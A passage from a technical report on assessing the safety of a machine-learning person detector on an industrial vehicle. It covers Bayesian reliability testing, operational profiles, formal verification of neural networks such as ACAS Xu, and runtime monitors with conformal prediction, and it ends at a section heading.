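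θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the hall vehicle's developers aimed for one miss in 100 million demands, ten times better than the required limit of 10⁻⁷. The table shows how many demands without a miss the assessor needs to be 95 per cent confident that the vehicle meets that limit.

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Demands without a miss | Vehicle-hours |
|---|---|---|
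| 90 per cent | 8.3 million | 830,000 |
| 50 per cent | 33 million | 3.3 million |
| 10 per cent | 57 million | 5.7 million |

The method therefore shortens the test only for an assessor who was already fairly confident. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a manufacturer wants to show that driverless cars cause no more fatal events per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor's prior confidence is 90 per cent, and 476 million if it is 10 per cent.

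A failure lengthens the test much more than in the classical calculation. If the lowest plausible miss rate is 10⁻¹⁰, one miss increases the hall vehicle's test from 8.3 million demands to 77 million, even with a prior confidence of 90 per cent. The worst case now assumes that good systems almost never fail, so a single failure is strong evidence against the vehicle.

The result depends mainly on the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90 per cent could be reasonable for a car whose learned software has a simple, conventionally verified safety system behind it. A vehicle that relies on the model alone lacks that basis for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that evidence from a manufacturer's earlier products would add little. If n similar products have all met their targets, and the assessor started from ignorance, the probability that the next one will do so is (n +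 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes, and someone would have had to demonstrate the reliability of each of those eight products as well.

The record of failures must also show which kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a classifier that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. After one failure, an assessor who knows only that it occurred can regain 95 per cent confidence with more testing, but an assessor who knows which kind it was may never regain it. This is because the assessor's statements allow that a good classifier may never make this kind of error, in which case a single one is decisive evidence that the classifier is bad.

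Setting a minimum rate for each kind of failure makes recovery possible, but it can require far more data. In one of Salako and Muhammad's illustrative scenarios, recovery takes about 10¹³ further classifications, a thousand times as many as when the assessor doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Less detailed data can therefore lead to a more optimistic conclusion, even with a method designed to be cautious. An assessor of the hall vehicle can avoid distinguishing misses from false alarms by counting only missed people, but the problem returns if the record separates misses in dust from misses in clear air.

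All these calculations also assume that demands are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by treating the probability of a failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown. Salako and Muhammad find that when the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence in their classifier rises at first as it works without failure, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failure may only mean that conditions have stayed easy. For the hall vehicle, three summer months without failure would be weak evidence of reliability in November, when the light is poor and people wear dark coats.

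Moving to another site raises a similar problem. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has completed the 69 million miles in one city. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, the car needs 170 million, more than in the first city, because the assessor has less reason to expect it to meet its goal in the second.

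### Weighting situations by how often they occur

A manufacturer can also divide the demands into situations, estimate the miss rate in each, and weight the results by the operational profile:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the miss rate in situation i, Opᵢ is the share of demands that occur in that situation, and λ is the overall miss rate. Suppose 99 per cent of the people who step in front of the vehicle are upright, and the model misses one in 100 million of them. The other 1 per cent are crouching, and the model misses one in 100,000 of them. The overall miss rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, just above the limit, and crouching people account for more than 90 per cent of the misses.

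The weighting corrects for a test whose mix of situations differs from actual use, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed. A situation that accounts for 1 per cent of demands needs 1 per cent of the 30 million tests, so the total across all situations is still 30 million. Reducing that total requires additional assumptions.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) divides the possible inputs into cells small enough that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. It uses a dataset to estimate how often inputs fall into each cell. It then generates random inputs within each cell and counts how many the model gets wrong, so each recorded example can stand for many similar ones.

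The method relies on seven assumptions. One is that the dataset reflects actual use. According to the paper, this may be false because developers often balance training data deliberately. Another is that the model's majority answer is the correct label in cells without recorded examples. This works if the model is usually right in that cell, but it hides cases where the model is consistently wrong.

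The results depend heavily on these assumptions. For an artificial dataset of points on a square, divided into 62,500 cells, the method estimated an error rate of 0.489 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.490 per cent at 97.5 per cent confidence. On ordinary test data, the same model had an error rate of 1.8 per cent. The small test set and the rule for empty cells could each explain part of this difference. The narrow margin between the estimate and its upper limit covers only errors in the estimates, not false assumptions. Even the 0.489 per cent estimate is almost 50,000 times the hall vehicle's limit, though it comes from a demonstration, not a product.

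Photographs have far too many possible cells to examine each one, so the method first compresses the images into a small number of features and then tests only a sample of cells. The result also depends on whether these features preserve what makes a person hard to detect.

The profile is also uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on groups of language models, estimates the profile from a usage log and calculates a range for each situation's share of demands instead of a single figure. For a situation that occurs m times in a log of M demands, the standard form of this method gives a range from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where the assessor chooses s and a larger s is more cautious. With s = 2 and a log of 10,000 demands, a situation that never appears in the log could account for up to 0.02 per cent of demands. If it did, and the model always failed in it, the overall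 miss rate would be 2,000 times the hall vehicle's limit.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate estimate for each situation, defined by conditions such as weather and time of day, and updates it with data from use. Each estimate starts with the equivalent of two imaginary tests, one passed and one failed, so it remains uncertain until enough real data arrive. When it is uncertain whether it is raining, the method divides each new result between the rainy and dry situations.

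Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of road images. The table shows the results for detecting people. The detection rates include the two imaginary tests.

| Situation | People in the test images | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 8,549 | 65 per cent |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 1,484 | 65 per cent |
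| Rainy night | 375 | 157 | 58 per cent |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 17 | 25 per cent |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog. That result is imprecise because it is based on only 22 people, and changing the starting assumption from pessimistic to optimistic moves it from 22 to 28 per cent. These are rates per image, not per demand. An engineer could respond by excluding fog from the operating conditions or by collecting more data in fog.

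*CUBICS* assumes that the failure rate is constant within each situation and that the list of situations is complete. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that misses may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. Dividing the situations more finely would help, but their number multiplies with every added condition, and many would have hardly any data. Having more situations also makes a low failure rate harder to show. With eight situations and the usual starting assumption, the hall vehicle would need about 80 million demands without a miss before its estimated average miss rate fell to 10⁻⁷, compared with ten million for a single situation. The method is therefore better at finding weak spots than at confirming PL d.

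### Simulating rare failures

A simulator can produce dangerous encounters much faster than a factory can. According to Zhao and colleagues, the driverless car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation by 2020. But if the simulator generates encounters in the same proportions as in reality, showing a miss rate of 10⁻⁷ still takes 30 million of them. Two statistical methods reduce this number.

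With importance sampling, the simulator generates difficult situations more often than they occur in reality, and the calculation gives failures in those situations less weight to compensate. Suppose people crouch in 0.1 per cent of real demands but in half of 10,000 simulated ones. Each miss of a crouching person then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 misses. If the model misses five of the 5,000 crouching people and none of the others, the estimated miss rate is 5 × 0.002/10,000, or one in a million. Without importance sampling, the test would have included only about ten crouching people, and the model would probably have detected them all.

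The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the tester knows where failures occur. Detecting all of the other 5,000 people in the example, who were upright, shows only that the model misses fewer than about one in 1,700 such people. If the model has trouble detecting people in reflective vests, which the tester did not think of, the estimate can be far too low without any sign of a problem.

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. The tester needs a measure of how close the model came to failing, such as how late it detected the person. The tester simulates a set of encounters, selects the worst tenth by this measure, generates variations of these and selects the worst tenth again. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁷ takes seven such steps to reach, because 0.1⁷ = 10⁻⁷. With 1,000 simulations per step, the tester needs 7,000 in total, whereas direct simulation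 would need tens of millions to produce a few failures.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* uses multilevel splitting on image collections to estimate how often small random changes to an image cause an error. The method measures sensitivity to image noise near known examples. It would not reveal that a detector fails to recognise fire-protection suits if no image contains one.

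Both methods assume that the simulator generates each kind of encounter as often as it really occurs, and that the model reacts to simulated people as it would to real ones. Salako and Muhammad point out that such methods typically need a validated simulator or other detailed information. A simulator is easiest to validate where failures are common. If the model misses one person in 100 in thick dust, a few thousand real encounters are enough to check whether the simulator gives a similar rate. If it misses one in ten million, the check would need several real misses, which would take more real encounters than the test the simulation was meant to replace. The manufacturer can therefore show that the simulator matches reality in difficult conditions, but has to assume that it also does in ordinary ones, where misses are rare.

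In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that confidence then depended on the test equipment and on the program that decides whether each answer is correct.

### What makes test data valid

Every method so far relies on the test data resembling actual use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A test on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94 per cent, while a test on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86 per cent. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Either test would give this figure if the tester weighted the results to match that ratio.

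For a complex environment, Wiesbrock proposes a model in which the tester specifies what can occur, how often, and which conditions depend on others, as snow depends on the season. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination and draws test cases accordingly. Wiesbrock demonstrates this for driverless trains, with tracks, signals, weather and road crossings. Ideally, the tester would keep dividing the situations into smaller groups until the failure rate is uniform within each group, but Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically.

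A public collection of images cannot replace such a profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that, for language models, a public dataset is only a proxy until someone establishes how it relates to actual use. A list of possible scenarios is also insufficient because it doesn't show how often each one occurs.

The test data must also be independent of the training data. If pictures of the same person in the same hall appear in both, the test partly measures what the model has memorised. Wiesbrock adds that a test based on the training data cannot reveal bias in those data. Developers also lose independence when they reuse a test to choose between versions of the model. Suppose they try twenty versions, all exactly at the limit and each with a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes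 is 64 per cent. Developers therefore need to test the final version on data that they did not use to choose it.

The demands within the test should also be independent of each other. A frozen model is deterministic, as Pai notes, so replaying a recording adds no evidence, and near-repetitions add little. In a hall with 200 employees, 30 million demands would mean 150,000 encounters with each employee, many in the same clothes and at the same spot. Demands from many halls provide much more evidence than the same number from one hall.

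Labels must be accurate enough for the reliability target. If the people who label the recordings overlook one person in 1,000, a test with 30 million demands contains about 30,000 unmarked people. These omissions matter only where the model also misses them, as it might miss someone in a dark coat in front of a dark rack. If the labellers overlook half of the people whom the model misses, the true miss rate is twice the measured one. The opposite error, such as marking a hanging coat as a person, is easier to correct because the test records a miss and an engineer can review the recording.

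A second source of information can uncover the hidden misses. It might be a laser scanner that records every object in the vehicle's path, or a staged test in which the tester knows when somebody steps out. A second trained model is less suitable, because it may miss the same things. False alarms are harder to judge during operation. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after the vehicle has braked does not show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to work out what would have happened without braking, and may get it wrong.

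Finally, the data must include enough examples of rarely seen people and postures. A test that matches the operational profile will contain few of them, and the overall miss rate can hide a serious risk to an individual. Suppose a wheelchair user accounts for 0.1 per cent of the demands in the hall, and the model misses one in 20,000 of these. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the overall miss rate, half of what PL d allows. But each time the wheelchair user enters the vehicle's path, the risk of a miss is 500 times the permitted average.

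Showing a miss rate of 10⁻⁷ for each such group would again take 30 million demands per group. A manufacturer can set a less strict limit for each group in addition to the overall target. To show that the model misses fewer than one wheelchair user in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 staged encounters without a miss, which takes 500 hours at one a minute. They would have to vary the wheelchair, the person, the clothing, the lighting and the direction of approach, because repeating one scene 30,000 times would provide little more evidence than running it once.

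## Proving properties of a trained model

A test with 30 million demands checks 30 million inputs. Formal verification can cover every input in a defined set, even an infinite one. An engineer specifies a set of inputs P and a set of acceptable outputs Q, and a program called a verifier tries to establish that a model f satisfies

f(x) ∈ Q for every x ∈ P

The verifier may prove that every input in P gives an output in Q, find a counterexample, or run out of time. A proof needs no operational profile, because it applies to rare inputs as much as to common ones. The method suits frozen models, which a verifier can treat as one long formula.

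### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Many neural networks use the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose a tiny network with two ReLU neurons sets the hall vehicle's speed, in metres per second, from the free distance ahead, x, in metres:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), speed = h₁ − h₂

The speed rises with the distance up to one metre per second, then stays constant. It therefore never exceeds 1.5 metres per second when x is between 0 and 4, and the manufacturer wants to prove this.

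Interval bound propagation works out the range of each neuron in turn. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 4, and h₂ between 0 and 3. The upper bound on the speed is the highest h₁ minus the lowest h₂, or 4 − 0 = 4, so the proof fails. The bound is too loose because it combines values that cannot occur together, since h₁ is 4 only when x is 4 and h₂ is 0 only when x is at most 1. Splitting the range of x into smaller pieces tightens the bounds.

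| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on the speed | Limit of 1.5 proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | −3 to 4 | No |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 0 to 3 | −2 to 4 | No |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |

Pieces half a metre wide are narrow enough, so checking seven of them proves the property for the whole range. With five inputs, splitting each range into seven pieces would make 16,807 combinations. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and splitting each range in half would make more than 10⁹²⁴ combinations.

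Verifiers for larger networks therefore usually split the problem into cases by neuron state. A ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through, and once every neuron's state is known, the network becomes a linear formula. In the example, h₁ always passes x through, so only the two states of h₂ need checking. If h₂ is zero, the speed is x, which is at most 1. If h₂ passes its input through, the speed is x − (x − 1) = 1.

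Better bounds can make even this unnecessary. Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron between two straight lines, which preserves its connection to the input. ReLU(x − 1) is never less than α(x − 1) for any α between 0 and 1, so

speed ≤ x − α(x − 1)

For x between 0 and 4, the right side is at most 4 − 3α. With α = 0 the bound is 4, no better than before, but α = 1 lowers it to 1, which proves the property at once. The leading verifiers search for good values of α automatically.

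### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Bound propagation without splitting is fast but incomplete, meaning that it may fail to prove a true property. If the verifier is correctly programmed, it never proves a false property. Some tools replace intervals with zonotopes or star sets, geometric shapes that fit a layer's possible outputs more closely.

Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether a property holds. *Reluplex* (2017) did this by extending a solver for linear constraints with rules for ReLU. Other complete methods translate the network into an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each uncertain neuron, or calculate the exact set of possible outputs. Branch and bound, currently the most successful approach, calculates linear bounds, splits the undecided cases and recalculates the bounds.

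How long a complete verifier needs in the worst case is an open question. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), so nobody knows an algorithm for it that is always fast. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) infers that complete verifiers must take exponential time in the worst case. Nobody had proved this, and its main support was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). *Parameterized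 Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) derives lower limits on running time from the hypothesis, so those limits are now unsupported. The new algorithm does not automatically make verifiers faster, because translating a network into 3-SAT can greatly enlarge the problem.

The difficulty of verifying a neural network depends heavily on its number of inputs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is hard in general even for a network with a single hidden layer and one output. But *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) proves that the computation needed for such a network grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. Each neuron divides the input space in two along a flat boundary,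 and the network is linear within each resulting region. With two inputs, 100 neurons create at most 5,051 regions, which a computer can check one by one, but with 100 inputs they can create 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for proving properties of neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or to do nothing. According to MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, the system originally looked up its advice in tables of about 2 GB. Developers replaced these with 45 neural networks totaling about 3 MB. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft.

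With so few inputs, all of them physical quantities, engineers can write down what the networks must do. One property, for example, is that a network must not advise doing nothing when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers check four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. In the original study, answers took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. By 2026, three verifiers could answer all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per question, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

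Aircraft can still come too close when the advice is correct at every moment. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore combined bounds on the networks' outputs with a calculation of every way an encounter could develop. They proved that systems inspired by ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within specified limits. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. A similar proof for the hall vehicle would hold only while its braking and people's walking speeds stayed within the assessed limits.

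The speed of current verifiers also matters when a model is updated. Repeating a test for PL d after retraining takes years, whereas a verifier can often recheck an ACAS Xu property in about two seconds. For a speed model with a few inputs, a verifier could therefore run the check that Mattiuzzo and colleagues wanted after every optimisation step. It would prove only the properties that someone had written down, so the rest of the validation would still be needed.

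### What verifiers can solve in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers answer the same questions on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had 16 main sets of questions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 24, with 3,373 questions in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94 per cent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The table shows the best result for several sets.

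| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of a bearing | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 39 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
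| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The four image tasks test whether the classification stays the same when the pixels change slightly. The result for VGG-16 shows that verification tools can sometimes handle a large network, but some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change. These rates do not measure how robust the networks are, because the organisers of several sets removed questions that were too easy.

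Another part of the competition report gives a better idea of robustness. Researchers trained networks specifically to make proofs easier, then tested them on 10,000 small photographs. One network classified 84 per cent correctly, and for 66 per cent α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only about 57 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35 per cent. A network may still classify a photograph correctly after a small change even without a proof, but these figures are far from one miss in ten million.

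The set closest to person detection uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO on 52-by-52-pixel images. The verifier must prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object after small changes to the image. The best tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

Verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. The winner had one such case. Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. On one set of image networks, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the next best tool reported 123. The set's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they acknowledge that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program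 can check. An assessor could then rely on a small checker instead of the verifier. This would help with tools such as Vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months, largely with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer on a vehicle rounds every result. If an output is very close to the limit, the proof may not hold for the program that runs on the vehicle. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by proving that the model stays within a slightly stricter limit than the machine needs.

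### The bearing study by EASA and Collins Aerospace

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied verification on a trained model from an industrial product. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the results, which the partners published in April 2023. The model estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance, so the model does not perform a safety function in flight.

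*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) turns requirements into properties that a verifier can check. Stability means that small disturbances of the sensor readings change the equipment's estimated life only slightly. Monotonicity means, roughly, that signs of increasing wear should not lengthen the estimated life. Both should hold for all possible readings, but the model has hundreds of inputs, so the researchers checked them only around points from the test data. They left showing how well these points represent the other possible readings to future work.

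EASA concludes that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its certification objectives, but that the tools need to handle larger models. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a Collins Aerospace presentation, suggests starting with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs, and explicitly excludes images. It also describes a check of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

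For functions with few inputs, engineers can cover the entire input space. Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, divides the space into regions and proves for each that the network's error stays below a threshold. Where the proof fails, the method generates more data and divides the region again. This avoids relying on selected test points, which limited the bearing study.

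### Models that are easier to analyse

Developers can also choose a type of model that makes proofs easy. A decision tree, like the one that checks for faults in the die-casting plant, compares one input with a threshold at each branch. Each path through the tree therefore covers a simple range for each input and ends in a fixed output. A tree with ten levels of comparisons has at most 1,024 paths. To prove a speed limit, a program lists the paths that end in a speed above the limit and checks whether their conditions can ever occur. Combining many trees often improves accuracy but makes proofs much harder, because the program must consider combinations of paths.

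In a monotone network, the output can only rise, or only fall, as a given input increases. Suppose the hall vehicle's speed never falls as the free distance grows and never rises as the load grows. The highest speed then occurs at the greatest distance with the lightest load, so a single calculation there proves the limit for every combination. Developers can guarantee that an output never falls by allowing only positive weights between neurons. With ReLU, however, such a network cannot produce a speed that rises and then levels off, as in the two-neuron example, so they need a different function in the neurons. Ordinary training does not guarantee monotonicity. In VNN-COMP 2026, four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks.

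Such models can replace a neural network when the inputs are a few meaningful measurements, such as pressure, distance or load, and the simpler model is accurate enough. In these cases, a manufacturer may not need machine learning at all. Cofer points out that ACAS Xu has conventional alternatives and uses neural networks to save memory or computing time. Images are different because no single pixel indicates a person. A brighter pixel may belong to a reflective vest or a lamp, so thresholds and monotonicity for individual pixels would be of little use.

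### Why nobody can specify every image of a person

For ACAS Xu, the set P is a range of distances, angles and speeds. Proving that the hall vehicle's detector finds everyone would require a formal definition of P as "every image containing a person", which nobody has.

Proofs for vision therefore usually start from a chosen image with a known label and cover only small changes to it. They rule out errors from slight sensor noise, which is useful. But if the person takes a step to the side, many pixels change by far more than 8/255, and the new image lies outside the proof. Let S be the set of all images for which a verifier has proved that the detector finds the person. The miss rate is then at most the probability that an image lies outside S:

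Pr(miss) ≤ Pr(x ∉ S)

Proofs could show PL d this way only if they covered all but one in every ten million demands. Checking that they cover that many would take a test as large as the one they were supposed to replace.

### Proofs for the control logic and for limited changes

A manufacturer can still prove properties of the functions around the detector, for instance that the vehicle always stops in time if the detector reports a person at least 2.88 metres away. Such a proof assumes that the detector reports the person, so the miss rate has to be measured by testing. Verifiers can also check learned versions of the barrier functions that keep a machine within its safe set. One VNN-COMP benchmark set tests whether such functions work for every possible state of a simulated system with two to six variables. Several tools solved all 12 cases, proving that the function works in six and finding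 counterexamples in the other six. A fixed limiter is simpler than a proof for a plain speed cap, so verification is most useful for rules that depend on several quantities.

Engineers can use a few numbers to describe a limited family of changes to the images themselves. Another set of cases does this for small movements of a camera indoors. The best tools proved that the classification stayed the same in 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. At that scale, covering one metre of travel would take 50,000 proofs, and that is only for a single direction in a scene where nothing else moves.

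With a generative model, a proof can cover larger changes in the picture. In one VNN-COMP set, a network generates a picture of a vehicle on the road from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as a single network and checks whether the estimate stays close to the specified distance. Five inputs are far easier to analyse than thousands of pixels. The best tools found eight proofs and 12 counterexamples for 21 questions. A manufacturer could build a similar generator for people in the factory hall and vary their distance, posture and lighting. The proof would then cover every picture the generator can produce, but not clothing that was missing from the generator's training data.

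## Monitoring, drift and updates after release

Tests and proofs apply only to the conditions they covered, and conditions in a factory hall change. A monitor is a second program that checks the trained model during operation and triggers a safe reaction, such as slowing or stopping the machine, when those tests and proofs may no longer apply.

### Checking inputs and internal values

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors by what they check. Each monitor accepts or rejects an image. An operating-condition monitor compares measurements, such as the light level in the hall, with the approved range. An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much the image differs from the training data. A model-error monitor checks the model's internal values or output for signs of a mistake.

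The researchers tested three types of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating-condition monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the approved approach path. The out-of-distribution detector measured four image properties, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The model-error monitor recorded the range of the model's internal values during correct detections and rejected images whose values fell outside it.

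The model made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 simulated images. With all three monitors, undetected errors fell to 10.5 per cent of images, but the monitors also rejected another 31.1 per cent that the model had handled correctly. In total, they rejected 41 per cent of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have reduced the errors to about 12 per cent, so most of the improvement came from using the model on fewer images.

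The researchers then degraded the images artificially. The table gives errors caught as a share of all errors, and false alarms as a share of the images the model handled correctly.

| Images | Model wrong | Out-of-distribution detector: errors caught | False alarms | Model-error monitor: errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
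| Dense fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Moderate frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

In dense fog, the out-of-distribution detector rejects almost every image, which is reasonable if dense fog is rare and the machine can stop safely. With moderate blur, neither monitor does better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

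Training a monitor on the detector's own mistakes gives better results than using a standard out-of-distribution detector. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) describe a monitor that compares a person detector's internal values with a general-purpose vision model's description of the same image. They trained it on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone, and set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. On photographs similar to the training data, the share of people missed in images the monitor accepted fell from 35.7 to 15.5 per cent. In rain, snow and fog, it fell only from 33.9 to 28.6 per cent. Standard out-of-distribution detectors hardly helped on the familiar photographs, because a person detector can miss people in ordinary scenes.

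A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is also high for a vehicle that takes ten images a second. If the alarms were independent, it would get one every two seconds on average. Waiting for several alarms in a row before stopping would reduce needless stops but use up part of the 0.8 seconds that the hall vehicle has to detect a person. The second vision model also takes time.

### Confidence and conformal prediction

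A monitor can also use the model's confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 99 per cent of the answers given with 99 per cent confidence are correct. Calibration does not make errors easy to find. Suppose a model outputs "nobody there" with 99.99 per cent confidence for every image and is wrong once in 10,000 images. It is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. Object detectors also usually give confidence scores only for objects they have found, so a person they miss has no score.

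Conformal prediction uses such scores to produce a set of possible answers with a guarantee. For the hall vehicle, the possible answers are "person" and "nobody". Developers collect n labelled images that they did not use in training, and score each by how poorly the model's output fits the true label. One possible score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to that label. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 images and α = 1 per cent, this is the 990th score. For a new image x, the set C(x) contains every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. The true answer y then satisfies

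Pr(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The vehicle drives on only if the set contains "nobody" and nothing else. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which will often produce sets with both answers and make the vehicle stop. The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same conditions satisfy this.

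The guarantee is an average over all images. If people appear in 1 per cent of images, a model can miss every one of them and still achieve 99 per cent coverage. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that coverage can fail for individual classes and when the proportions of the classes change. Developers can avoid the first problem by calibrating only on encounters with people, but for α = 10⁻⁷ they need about ten million such encounters. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so every set must contain both answers and the vehicle never moves.

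A change in conditions weakens the guarantee. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a limit on the loss. With many calibration examples, the error rate can rise from α to at most

α + 2d − d²

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If α is 1 per cent and d is 0.05, the guaranteed limit rises to almost 11 per cent. If α is 10⁻⁷, a d of only 10⁻⁷ triples it, and nobody could measure such a small change in a factory hall.

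New calibration data can restore the guarantee. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), predictions of pedestrians' paths reached an average coverage of 90.9 per cent, against a target of 90, in five scenes excluded from training. The paper used half of each new scene's test data for calibration. It presents the result as robustness to new conditions, but a vehicle arriving in a new hall would not have such data yet. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates with the model's predicted labels instead of true ones. This reduces the loss of coverage but produces larger prediction sets, which would make the vehicle stop more often.

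### Monitors generated from written rules

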